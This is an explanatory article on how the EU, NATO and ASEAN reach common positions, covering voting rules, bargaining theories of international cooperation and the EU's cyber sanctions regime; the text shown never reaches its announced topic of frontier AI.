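# How the EU, NATO and ASEAN reach common positions on risky technologies, and what that means for frontier AI

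## What is a common position, and how do the EU, NATO and ASEAN reach one?

A common position is a stance that a group of states adopts together and that each member expects the others to follow or defend. It may be law or a promise with no legal force. Governments have reached common positions on cyberattacks, exports of sensitive goods, biotechnology and, lately, artificial intelligence. They have done much of that work through three organisations: the European Union (EU), a political and economic union of 27 states; the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America; and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025.

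Greece belongs to both the EU and NATO, and the two memberships carry different duties. In 1999 NATO decided to bomb the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Greek government did not block the decision but kept its forces out of the combat missions, as it was free to do, according to Leo Michel's memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024). A formal EU position leaves a government less freedom. Article 29 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) requires member states to "ensure that their national policies conform to the Union positions".

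### Four grades of legal weight

Binding law is the strongest form of common position. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a government that ignores it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Treaties also bind the states that ratify them, though few are backed by such a court. ASEAN's protocol on settling disputes separates law from other texts by defining an "ASEAN instrument" as a written agreement among ASEAN members that creates rights and obligations under international law. The ASEAN Charter of 2007 meets that definition. It entered into force on 15 December 2008, and ASEAN registered it with the United Nations the following year.

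Of the three, only the EU can make legally binding foreign-policy decisions. Ministers adopt them under the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP), and they commit governments "in the positions they adopt and in the conduct of their activity". Governments must also uphold the Union's positions at international conferences, including those that only some EU members attend. But ministers cannot pass legislation under the CFSP, and the Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over it. The Court can enforce the boundary between foreign policy and the EU's other powers, and can review certain decisions, chiefly sanctions on named people and firms.

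In a political declaration, leaders or ministers state a shared view or intention. NATO allies, for example, have used summit declarations since 2014 to gradually strengthen their language on nuclear deterrence. Declarations create no legal duties, but a government that contradicts one it has joined loses credibility. ASEAN's declarations carry slightly more weight, because in Article 2 of the ASEAN Charter the members undertake to adhere to the "fundamental principles" those declarations contain.

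A voluntary norm is an agreed standard of conduct that creates no legal duty, for example that no state should damage another's power grid by cyberattack in peacetime. Governments often put norms in declarations, though a declaration may only condemn a single event. A norm describes how states should behave in future, so other governments can judge later conduct against it.

### How members differ

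All three organisations are heterogeneous blocs: standing groups whose members differ widely in industry, security interests or capacity.

Some members sell a technology and others only buy it. The analyst Jan Muś wrote in EUalive's *CFSP* in September 2026 that some EU economies do the high-technology part of production while others supply cheap components and labour. Under a ban on exporting a machine, the country that builds it loses orders and jobs, while most of its neighbours lose little. Muś adds that economic structure does not settle how a government will vote, but it does affect what the country stands to gain or lose from each choice.

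Members also feel threatened to different degrees. Any NATO ally can ask for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty when it believes its security is at risk. Allies had done so nine times by September 2025, according to NATO's *The consultation process and Article 4*. Türkiye made five of the requests, over Iraq, Syria and terrorist attacks. The other four concerned Russia and came from states on or near the alliance's eastern edge. One of these was a joint request by eight governments on the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. No ally in western Europe or North America had made a request.

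The remaining difference among members is their capacity to act, which is clearest in ASEAN, where Singapore and Laos are under the same rules. The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) lists narrowing the "development gap" among members as one of ASEAN's purposes. It also requires every member to pay an equal share of the secretariat's budget, which tends to limit that budget to what the poorest can afford. If a rule calls for laboratories, inspectors or a cyber agency, some of these governments can easily pay for them and others cannot.

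### How the EU decides

EU foreign policy decisions need unanimity in the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. One vote against blocks a decision, but an abstention does not. Any member government can make a proposal, and so can the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, currently Kaja Kallas. When a matter calls for a rapid decision, the High Representative must call the ministers together within 48 hours, or sooner in an emergency. A committee of ambassadors advises the ministers, who decide within guidelines that the heads of state and government set in the European Council. Admitting new members, harmonising indirect taxes and setting the long-term budget also need unanimity, according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity* page.

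Under Article 31 of the treaty, a government that dislikes a decision but does not want to block it can use constructive abstention, which means abstaining and adding a formal declaration. It then need not apply the decision or, if the matter is military, help pay for it. It must still accept that the decision commits the Union, and must refrain from anything likely to impede it. The decision fails if the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and also hold at least a third of the EU's population. In a union of 27, that takes at least nine states, and nine small ones would not meet the population threshold.

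The treaty also lets ministers settle a few foreign policy questions by majority, for instance when they implement a decision already in force. A government can still stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The High Representative then looks for a solution that government can accept. If that fails, the ministers may, by qualified majority, refer the matter to the European Council, which must decide unanimously. Decisions with military or defence implications never go to a majority vote.

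Governments disagree about whether to loosen the unanimity rule. In September 2026 eleven of them, including France, Germany and Spain, wrote to Kallas asking for more constructive abstention and more majority voting, as Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports. Without that, they wrote, "we will have legitimacy but no strength". Smaller states tend to see the veto as a possible lifeline, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux*. Muś gives grounds for their concern, since a government without a veto has to build coalitions and trade concessions, which larger, richer states do more easily. The treaty allows the European Council to extend majority voting, but only by unanimous decision, so an early change is unlikely.

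The Commission drafts ordinary legislation, and the Council adopts about 80% of EU laws by qualified majority rather than unanimity, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page. A proposal passes when at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Thirteen states of any size can therefore block a law, as can four or more states with more than 35% of the population. The minimum of four prevents Germany, France and Italy, which together hold nearly half the EU's people, from blocking a law on their own. If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, the threshold for states rises to 72%, or 20 of 27. An abstention counts as a vote against, whereas under unanimity it does not prevent adoption.

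The voting rules also favor the Commission's draft, because ministers can often accept it by majority but need unanimity to amend it when the Commission objects.

If all 27 EU members cannot agree within a reasonable period, a smaller group can go ahead without the rest, according to the Council of the EU's *Enhanced cooperation* page. At least nine members must take part, and the resulting rules bind only them. In foreign policy, however, the Council must authorise the group unanimously, so this route is hardest to use where vetoes are most common.

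The EU's lending to Ukraine shows how such an arrangement works and how it can come under strain. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine, using enhanced cooperation to leave out Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia. B.T.'s *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026) reports that those three neither guarantee the loan nor pay interest on it. When the Commission proposed a further €45 billion in November 2026, 24 governments backed it, though Bulgaria would join only the non-military part. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted every member to contribute and threatened to stop talks on the EU's next long-term budget, which provides regional funds to the reluctant states.

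### How NATO decides

NATO does not vote. It decides by consensus, meaning every ally must find a decision acceptable. No article of its 1949 treaty sets out this practice, and the treaty gives almost no guidance on how to decide, except that inviting a new member requires unanimous agreement. NATO says consensus has been its sole basis for decisions since 1949, and it applies the practice in every committee. The Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel* instead describes consensus as a norm that developed over time.

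The Secretary General, an ally or the International Staff (NATO's civilian officials) can make a proposal, though in practice the International Staff do most of the drafting. Diplomats then sound one another out in committees, bilateral talks and national capitals, and they settle most questions before the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, takes them up. When the allies need a written text and some ambassadors still lack instructions, the chair circulates a draft with a deadline. If no ally objects in writing by then, the draft is adopted. An ally that objects "breaks silence", and the text normally goes back to committee. NATO does not publish who objected, although governments sometimes leak it.

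Under NATO's silence procedure, a government can let a decision pass by not objecting, without having to say yes. Greece did not object to the 1999 intervention over Kosovo, although polls found 95% of the Greek public against it. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the United States Congress, contrasted this procedure with the EU's search for unanimity. The two do differ, but less than it seems, because an EU government can abstain. NATO's procedure is more private, since a silent ally leaves no recorded vote or abstention.

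Governments with very different national laws can join the same consensus because joining does not strictly oblige them to take part. For example, before troops can be sent abroad for operations other than collective defence, German law requires a simple majority in parliament, while Hungarian law requires two-thirds.

Members can still block consensus. In early 2003 Türkiye, fearing an attack from Iraq, asked its NATO allies to plan its defence, and France, Germany and Belgium objected. After several days Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and the committee quickly reached consensus. NATO can no longer do this, because France rejoined the military structures in 2009 and the committee closed a year later.

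### How ASEAN decides

Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle of decision-making. Drafts pass up through several levels of meetings. Senior officials work for the ministers in their field, and the Charter's January 2026 reprint lists dozens of these ministerial bodies, including one for digital affairs. These bodies report to three councils, which cover political and security, economic, and socio-cultural matters. The foreign ministers prepare the Summit, where the leaders meet twice a year. A different member chairs each year, in alphabetical order. The Secretary-General may help governments reach agreement but can speak for ASEAN only within a mandate they have approved.

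If consensus fails, the Summit "may decide how a specific decision can be made". In practice, this does little to get around the veto, because the Charter gives the leaders no voting rule of their own, and any one of them can refuse the alternative procedure just as a minister refused the original text.

Article 21 allows flexible participation under a formula called ASEAN Minus X. For example, if all eleven governments have agreed to open a market, they may also agree that eight will start now and the other three later. The formula applies only to carrying out economic commitments, and all members must consent to its use, so they cannot use it to launch a policy that one of them opposes. Proposals to extend it to other subjects have not succeeded, according to Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Crisis and the Challenge of Maintaining ASEAN Consensus*.

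In external relations, ASEAN members must "coordinate and endeavour to develop common positions", which requires them only to try to agree.

### Who can enforce

| | Who drafts | Who can block | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legislation | The Commission | Thirteen states, or four or more with over 35% of the population | The Commission and the Court of Justice |
| EU foreign policy | Any member or the High Representative | Usually any one member | The Council and the High Representative, by political means; the Court in a few cases |
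| NATO | Mainly the International Staff | Any one ally | Nobody; allies apply pressure |
| ASEAN | Officials and ministers, under the yearly chair | Any one member | The Summit |

Pressure from allies and commanders can change how a NATO member acts. In Afghanistan, several governments restricted where and how commanders could use their troops, and other allies complained that their own soldiers were carrying too much of the risk. Commanders pressed governments on this in public and in private, and the number of restrictions fell. NATO has no procedure for suspending a member, though in 2003 the United States Senate recommended, in a non-binding provision, that the allies discuss creating one.

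ASEAN has more formal procedures on paper. Members can take a dispute to mediation or arbitration, and the Secretary-General monitors whether governments comply with the outcome and reports to the Summit. A member affected by another's non-compliance can also refer the matter to the Summit, and the organisation can refer a serious breach of the Charter. The leaders at the Summit, including the leader of the government at fault, then decide.

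## Why do states with opposed interests ever agree?

Governments sign an agreement because each expects to do better with it than without it, and rarely because they want the same thing. If there is no agreement, the existing rules usually stay in force. Each government compares a proposal with this fallback rather than with its own ideal, so two governments with quite different aims can accept the same text if both prefer it to the fallback.

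### Five states and one rule

Suppose five states, A to E, are negotiating a common rule on exports of a dangerous machine. The rule can be anything from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). If the talks fail, the existing weak controls stay in place at 2. Each state accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preference as the existing controls. A, for example, wants 3, which is 1 unit from the existing controls, so it accepts anything from 2 to 4.

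| State | Prefers | Accepts if the fallback is 2 | Accepts if the fallback is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 |
| C | 6 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| D | 8 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| E | 9 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

If all five must agree, the rule can be no stricter than 4, although three of them want 6 or more. If four votes are enough, the others can outvote A, and the rule can be as strict as 6, the most that B will accept. An opt-out for A also allows a rule of 6, which the other four apply among themselves while A stays at 2.

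The states that want a strict rule can also win consent through side payments, which are benefits, such as money or help with costs, given to another state in return for its agreement. Suppose a deal at 4 is within reach. Moving it to 6 brings C, D and E 2 units closer to what they want, a total gain of 6, and takes A and B 2 units further away, a total loss of 4. C, D and E can therefore pay A and B 2 units each and still be 2 units better off in total. Side payments could not secure a move from 6 to 8, because A, B and C would lose 6 units in total and D and E would gain only 4.

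The total payment A and B need depends on what happens if they refuse. If refusing means going back to 2 instead of settling on the deal at 4, B needs no payment, because 6 and 2 are equally far from its preference. A needs 2 units, so the total falls from 4 to 2.

A crisis can have the same effect as a payment. Suppose an accident shows that the old controls are worthless and the fallback drops from 2 to 0. The fallback is now 3 units from A's preferred rule, so A accepts anything up to 6. A rule at 6 can then pass unanimously, even though no state's preferred rule has changed.

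The example assumes that each government speaks for a united country, knows what the others will accept and keeps its promises. It also assumes that nobody suffers from what a state does after opting out. Any of these assumptions can fail in real negotiations.

### Negotiating at home and abroad

The American political scientist Robert Putnam dropped the assumption that each country is united. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with parties, ministries and interest groups at another table at home. A country's "win-set" is all the agreements that would get enough support at home in a yes-or-no decision. Putnam calls this decision ratification, and it need not be a vote in parliament. It fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity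 programme that their government has negotiated.

Two governments can agree only where their win-sets, the deals each could get approved at home, overlap. The ranges in the table are simple win-sets. In Putnam's theory, a win-set is narrower when people at home lose little from having no agreement, so he expected relatively self-sufficient countries, such as the United States, to make fewer agreements and bargain harder over them. Domestic rules also matter. The United States Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds, which leaves a president fewer acceptable deals than a simple majority would.

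A narrow win-set can help a negotiator. During the talks on the Panama Canal, American negotiators repeatedly reminded Panama that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But if both sides' win-sets are narrow, they may not overlap. Putnam's example is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, in which one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements before the two countries went to war.

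Division within a country sometimes makes it easier to reach a deal with. Putnam imagines voters choosing between deal X, deal Y and no deal. Suppose 45% want X and would rather have no deal than Y, 45% want Y and would rather have no deal than X, and the remaining 10% like Y best but prefer X to no deal. Either deal then gets 55% against no deal, so the negotiator can agree to either one. If instead 90% want X and reject Y, only X will pass.

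Putnam developed the theory from the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to extra government spending and tax measures worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a minority inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but pretended to be reluctant. Foreign pressure gave these minorities enough influence to prevail, and the governments carried out almost all of the package.

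The summit also shows how issue linkage works. Governments settle several subjects in one package, so that a country that loses on one can gain on another. Most Americans with influence over the decision might oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in return for more export jobs. Congress could not create those jobs by making Germany and Japan grow faster, but the president could negotiate for that growth and so change the balance of support at home. Putnam made a similar point about side payments: a concession helps a deal most when it wins over an undecided group, even if another concession would benefit the country as a whole more.

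A leader may also sign in good faith and then fail to win approval at home. Putnam called this "involuntary defection". If other governments fear it, they may demand better terms in advance or refuse to deal.

The theory explains past agreements better than it predicts new ones, because nobody can observe a win-set directly. Even the negotiators in Bonn usually misjudged one another's domestic politics. Putnam accepted that he was offering a metaphor and that "metaphors are not theories", but he argued, fairly, that the idea still leads to claims researchers can check. For example, leaders who play at both tables should aim their concessions and trade retaliation at undecided groups in the other country, while leaders who treat countries as single actors would have no reason to.

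### Why unanimity can leave bad rules in place

The problem continues after states reach an agreement, because the agreement becomes the new fallback. Suppose the five states adopt a rule of 4 and later reopen it, with 4 as the fallback. B wants exactly 4 and A wants something looser, so neither will accept a stricter rule. C, D and E will not accept a looser one. The rule stays at 4 even though moving to 6 would bring more gains than losses.

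In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) found a problem of this kind in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, and in the areas of West German policy that the federal and regional governments ran together. In both systems, member governments took part directly in central decisions, and in practice all of them had to agree. Scharpf argued that this arrangement systematically produces poor policies when each government bargains to protect its own share. In his view, governments can avoid this only if they treat the matter as a common problem and look for the best overall solution.

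Scharpf's main European case was the Common Agricultural Policy. It kept food prices far above world levels and produced huge surpluses, so Europeans paid more as shoppers and paid again as taxpayers to buy, store and dispose of the excess. Small farmers still did not earn an acceptable income. Yet no government left the Community or handed the matter to a stronger central authority. Scharpf argued that each preferred the existing arrangement to either alternative. He called it a trap because governments were unhappy with the results but had no wish to change the system that produced them.

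The EU's later history counts against the theory to some extent. Over the following decades governments moved most legislation to majority voting, so they could evidently escape the trap. But they kept unanimity for foreign policy and a few other subjects, so the theory still fits the areas that governments guard most closely, though it fits the EU as a whole poorly.

### Holding out for better terms

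All five states prefer a rule of 3 to the fallback of 2, so they have a reason to agree. But A wants 3 and the others would like to push the rule to 4. Even under unanimity, then, each side can wait for the other to give in.

Many scholars in the 1980s paid little attention to this kind of delay. They saw cooperation mainly as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if neither cheats. States that expect to meet again can threaten to retaliate, so cooperation should be easier the more they care about the future. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states must first settle which agreement to enforce. Caring about the future helps them enforce it but can also make them bargain harder.

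In Fearon's model two states choose between two possible deals, x and y. The value of a deal to state 1 is a number between 0 and 1, and its value to state 2 is 1 minus that number. State 1 therefore prefers x, the higher number, and state 2 prefers y. Until one of them concedes, they pay running costs of c₁ and c₂ for having no agreement. The discount rate r measures how much less they value a benefit when it comes later, so a low r means that they care a great deal about the future. If they do not settle at once, the average wait is:

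t = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate r is 10% a year. The formula gives an average wait of one year, and the states settle within that year about 63% of the time. If r falls to 5%, the average wait doubles to two years, because a state that cares more about the future gains more from winning the better deal, which it will enjoy for a long time, and loses less by waiting another month.

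The same low discount rate (r) makes the eventual deal easier to enforce. So do quick detection of cheating, small gains from cheating and large losses from having no agreement. Fearon also found that, between two equally powerful states, an even-handed deal is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the state that gets less is more tempted to break it.

Critics can fairly say that the delay comes from allowing only two deals. In many bargaining models the sides can split the difference, and if each knows what the other will accept, they settle immediately, however much they value the future. Fearon admitted that bargaining theory does not settle the question, but replied that states do not usually know what the others will accept. A government that would suffer little without a deal may have to hold out to show this, so the delay can return even when compromise is possible. New offers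 can also be difficult to make, since a leader may need to rebuild agreement among ministries and interest groups each time.

The Kennedy Round of world trade talks offers some support for Fearon's model, in which governments have less to gain by waiting when less time remains to make a deal. Governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Earlier deadlines, which the negotiators had set for themselves, had little effect. This does not prove the model because, as Fearon noted, complexity, technical disagreement and domestic politics also slow talks down.

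### Promises that are easy to keep

Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a rule that they expect others to break. The agreements that exist are therefore a selected group, which affects what we can learn from them. In the early 1990s, several scholars observed that states nearly always keep their treaties even though violators are rarely punished, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

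Downs and colleagues describe a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals. She hears about as few wrong notes at its concerts as at those in a rival district that has cut nothing, and concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, defined in the paper as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was shallow by this standard, since it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues also cite the economist Scott Barrett's finding that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may not have added much to what countries would have achieved separately.

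A deep agreement offers larger gains, but it also makes cheating more tempting. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country responds to a violation by suspending cooperation for two periods. Even the harshest threat, never to cooperate again, can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

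Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes are the best-known members of what these critics call the "managerial" school. They argued that most breaches come from unclear texts, weak administrations and economic shocks, and rarely from deliberate cheating. In their view, punishment is expensive and may hurt states that did nothing wrong, so it is better to clarify the rules, make states' conduct visible and help governments that are unable to comply.

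Downs and colleagues replied with cases in which governments or firms knowingly broke the rules. Japan, for example, built the cruiser *Atago* 20% larger than announced while a naval treaty limited warship tonnage. Their strongest case is oil pollution. Until 1978 tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as the rules allowed. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see, and gave ports the power to detain ships without a certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and nearly all owners complied. The new rule was easier both to check and to enforce, so the case partly supports both schools. Downs and colleagues also conceded that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

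### Depth against breadth

If deep agreements are hard to enforce, one option is to leave out the states most likely to break them. In the five-state example, leaving out A lets the others move from 4 to 6. Downs and colleagues suggest that excluding such states may explain why many deep agreements have few members while large ones tend to be shallow, but they say they do not know whether states really have to choose between depth and size.

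A shallow agreement that includes everyone could be the first stage of a deeper one. International agreements usually start small and grow broader and deeper as the parties come to trust one another, according to C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate policy from an American research organisation. The paper acknowledges that this gradual growth takes time and may come too late to prevent the harm.

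States can also sign several agreements at once, with different members for different parts of a problem. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, call the result a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of specific agreements with no overall authority. They expect a single comprehensive agreement only when the most powerful states want similar things across the whole subject. When those states' interests diverge, they may prefer a regime complex to any comprehensive agreement they could realistically get.

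In climate policy, almost every state joined the United Nations convention, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Governments meanwhile worked in smaller groups. In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. Keohane and Victor also cite studies finding that the Montreal Protocol has done much more than Kyoto to limit warming, because many of the chemicals it covers are greenhouse gases.

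A small group can limit its benefits to members, so a state that refuses the obligations also loses the benefits. But governments must expect to receive those benefits. The George W. Bush administration, for example, created the Asia Pacific Partnership for six countries to work together on low-carbon technology. Parts of the administration remained hostile to any effort against global warming, and other governments doubted that the promised benefits would appear.

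With many overlapping bodies, a government can take its case to whichever one suits it best, and the rules may conflict. Keohane and Victor accept that such a regime complex is not automatically better, and they list standards it has to meet, including coherence, effectiveness and accountability. Their main defence is that it should be compared with a comprehensive agreement that governments would actually accept, which would probably be weak. This defence is persuasive where each group's efforts do some good by themselves, but much less so where one state outside the group can cancel what the members achieve.

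### When one outsider can undo the rest

In a weakest-link problem, everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. Barrett has used smallpox eradication as a leading example. As long as the virus circulated in one country, travellers could carry it to others, so countries that had got rid of it still had to guard against its return. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

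The result for the five states changes if the machine is equally dangerous wherever a buyer obtains it, because everyone's protection is then only as good as the laxest rule. If A opts out, the other four adopt a rule of 6, but buyers go to A and actual protection stays at 2. A unanimous rule of 4 protects everyone better, and a unanimous rule of 6, which A would accept if the others paid it 2 units, is better still. In a weakest-link problem like this one, a side payment to the reluctant state may therefore be worth more than a stricter rule among the willing. If the state is willing but poor, the payment can take the form of equipment and trained staff.

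Few problems are pure weakest-link problems. A country can vaccinate its own people or inspect goods at its border, which limits the damage a careless neighbour can do. But it then has to keep paying for these defences, whereas eradicating smallpox allowed every country to stop routine vaccination against it.

An outsider can also profit from the restraint of others. If B, C, D and E stop selling the machine, manufacturers in A can take their customers. B was only just willing to accept 6, so losing orders to A gives it good reason to refuse.

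## How did the EU come to punish cyberattacks jointly?

At the start of 2017, EU governments had not agreed on how to respond together to a cyberattack from abroad. By May 2019, they had a law that obliges all of them to freeze the assets of listed attackers and refuse them entry. They did this without a common procedure for deciding which foreign state, if any, was behind an attack, and each government still decides that for itself.

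### From toolbox to law

The Netherlands started the process in 2016, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council, with an informal paper on deterring cyberattacks jointly. Ministers adopted the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox in June 2017, a month after WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, hit victims in more than 150 countries. In *The Role of Member States in Influencing the EU Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Mentz (2026) describes the toolbox's five types of joint response: helping other countries prevent attacks, working with them diplomatically, issuing statements and protests, imposing sanctions, and backing a member state's own lawful response.

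The ministers still needed a separate legal act to impose sanctions, and they disagreed about it. In 2018 Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and the United Kingdom, then still a member, jointly argued for one. That October, after an attempted hack of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, EU leaders called for a sanctions regime specific to cyberattacks, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Italy resisted because its government wanted the EU to relax its existing sanctions against Russia, not create new ones.

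Seven months later Italy let through the law, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks threatening the Union* (2019), usually cited as 2019/797. It covers attacks from outside the EU that have a "significant effect", and failed attempts that could have had one. Ministers judge the effect by the disruption, the number of people and member states affected, the money lost and the data stolen. They may also respond to attacks on non-EU countries and international organisations.

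### What each government kept

Some governments feared losing the right to decide whom to blame. Attribution, a public or official finding of who carried out a cyberattack, can damage relations with a powerful country and often rests on secret intelligence. During the toolbox negotiations in 2017, Hungary objected that the wording on common attribution was unclear, and Britain asked whether a state could still trigger a response before the EU had a common position. The preamble to the 2019 decision addresses both concerns. It describes attribution to a foreign state as "a sovereign political decision" that each government is free to make for itself, and adds that imposing a sanction does not amount to attribution. A minister can therefore vote to sanction a Russian officer without formally accusing Russia.

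Italy was reluctant to sanction Russia itself. The decision allows sanctions on people, companies and other bodies but not on states, and the list of names was empty when ministers adopted it. Agreeing on a procedure before choosing targets was easier because no government yet knew whose friends or trading partners would be affected.

In practice, sanctioning a state's officials for a cyberattack comes close to blaming the state. In October 2020 the EU sanctioned Igor Kostyukov, the head of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and one of the GRU's units over the 2015 hack of the German parliament. Legally, this did not attribute the attack to Russia, but the Russian government almost certainly understood the implication.

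Governments also kept control over each use of the law. Article 6 requires them to agree unanimously on every name added to the sanctions list, and under Article 10 the decision expired after a year unless ministers renewed it. The expiry date reverses the trap that Scharpf described, because the rule lapses unless every government agrees to keep it. A doubtful government therefore risked little by saying yes in 2019. But any government can later threaten to block renewal in order to win something else.

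The travel ban lets a country that hosts an international organisation admit a listed person to its meetings when it is obliged to. A government can also admit someone for urgent humanitarian reasons or for certain diplomatic talks, provided it notifies the other governments in writing and none objects within two working days. If one does object, a qualified majority can still grant the exemption. This is the only provision in the decision where ministers gave up the veto, and a majority can use it only to soften a sanction.

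The Council must give the people on the list its reasons and review the listing if they send comments. They can also go to court, and national authorities can release frozen money for food, rent or lawyers. The eight governments that campaigned for sanctions in 2018 had asked for such guarantees. They had also reassured the others that the regime would not stop governments from "individually calling out those we think are responsible".

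Each government is free to decide until the vote, but the result is binding. Once a name is on the list, all 27 governments must freeze that person's or body's assets, including any government that privately doubts the evidence.

### Five attacks and the first names

The Council imposed the first cyber sanctions in July 2020, on six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea, and added more listings in October. *Attribution* (2021), a study from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), examines how consistently the EU classified five incidents behind these sanctions technically, legally and politically. WannaCry and NotPetya were destructive attacks, and NotPetya, in 2017, was among the costliest on record. The hack of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and Cloud Hopper, a campaign that the EU linked to Chinese citizens, were espionage.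 The fifth incident was the failed attempt to hack the OPCW.

The SWP researchers break attribution into three kinds of work, which can lead to different conclusions. Technical attribution compares traces in the victim's computers, such as network logs and fragments of malicious code, with those from earlier attacks. This rarely shows who gave the order, since hacker groups reuse one another's code and can plant false clues. Investigators first tied the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde to Islamic State, and later concluded that someone else had staged it to look that way. Legal attribution requires evidence against particular people that will stand up in court, so intelligence is often of limited use. Political attribution is a government's choice to name the attacker, in private or in public, and it may decide not to do so during a crisis or when its sources are at risk.

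Only a few member states, among them Sweden, the Netherlands, Estonia, Austria, France and Germany, had both the technical ability and the will to share what they knew through the EU's intelligence analysis unit. The EU depended heavily on American and British intelligence for the rest. As a result, months or years passed between an attack and the sanctions for it.

Governments were also reluctant to defend the sanctions they had agreed. Only six of the 27 publicly reaffirmed the 2020 sanctions against Russia. Germany had pushed for sanctions over the Bundestag hack, yet was slow to condemn the perpetrators in public. Some of the Russian officers on the cyber list already faced the same travel ban and asset freeze under another EU regime, so the new listing added no restrictions on them.

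The SWP researchers recommended common standards of evidence, including a single scale for every government to express how sure it was. They wanted a larger role for the EU's own analysts and heavier penalties for attacks like NotPetya than for everyday espionage. They also proposed adopting cyber sanctions by qualified majority. The evidence for this last proposal is limited, since all five cases ended in sanctions and so cannot show how many other attacks went unpunished because governments failed to agree.

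### What governments asked for

Mentz's thesis studies the same disagreement through what governments asked for, using 204 statements that member states made between 2017 and 2025. The statements come from two news services and from Council papers that include governments' edits to drafts. Mentz coded each one for several features, such as support for common action or for national autonomy, then coded them all again with the countries' names hidden and resolved differences between the two rounds. Support for common action appeared in 138 statements and support for national autonomy in 38.

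These totals make agreement look easier than it was, because they include cases in which a government sent back a draft paragraph unchanged. Mentz warns against reading much into the numbers. Italy, for example, favoured autonomy in nine of its eleven statements. In 2021 it struck out a sentence welcoming an informal network of cyber diplomats. When a draft invited governments to explore establishing a cyber intelligence working group, Italy changed the wording so that they would explore its "benefits and possible mechanisms" instead.

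The Netherlands, Sweden and the Baltic states strongly supported the toolbox but sometimes asked for weaker commitments. Mentz presumes that they did so to keep the support of more reluctant governments. Their requests mostly concerned attribution and intelligence sharing, over which even strong supporters wanted to keep control. Britain had argued in 2017 that no state was likely to share all its evidence with all the others.

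The EU's use of the toolbox has also depended on whether the victim wants a joint response. After hackers attacked Ireland's health service in 2021, the Irish government did not call for one, but Poland, which was also attacked that year, did.

### From solidarity to joint blame

Governments updated the toolbox in the Council of the EU's *Revised Implementing Guidelines of the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox* (June 2023). Until then they had mostly reacted to one incident at a time. They now also prepare "strategic response notes", long-term plans for dealing with a particular group of attackers, with several measures to use together or in turn.

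The guidelines also set out how to reach a joint response. A member state or the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, reports an attack. EU analysts brief a working party of national officials, using what governments have chosen to send, and any member can then propose a response. The officials weigh the options, guided by ambassadors, and can also discuss whether to name the attacker. They should consider, among other things, the risk of escalation and the damage to relations with the country concerned. If the officials want sanctions, ministers decide whether to impose them. Governments do not have to share intelligence at any stage.

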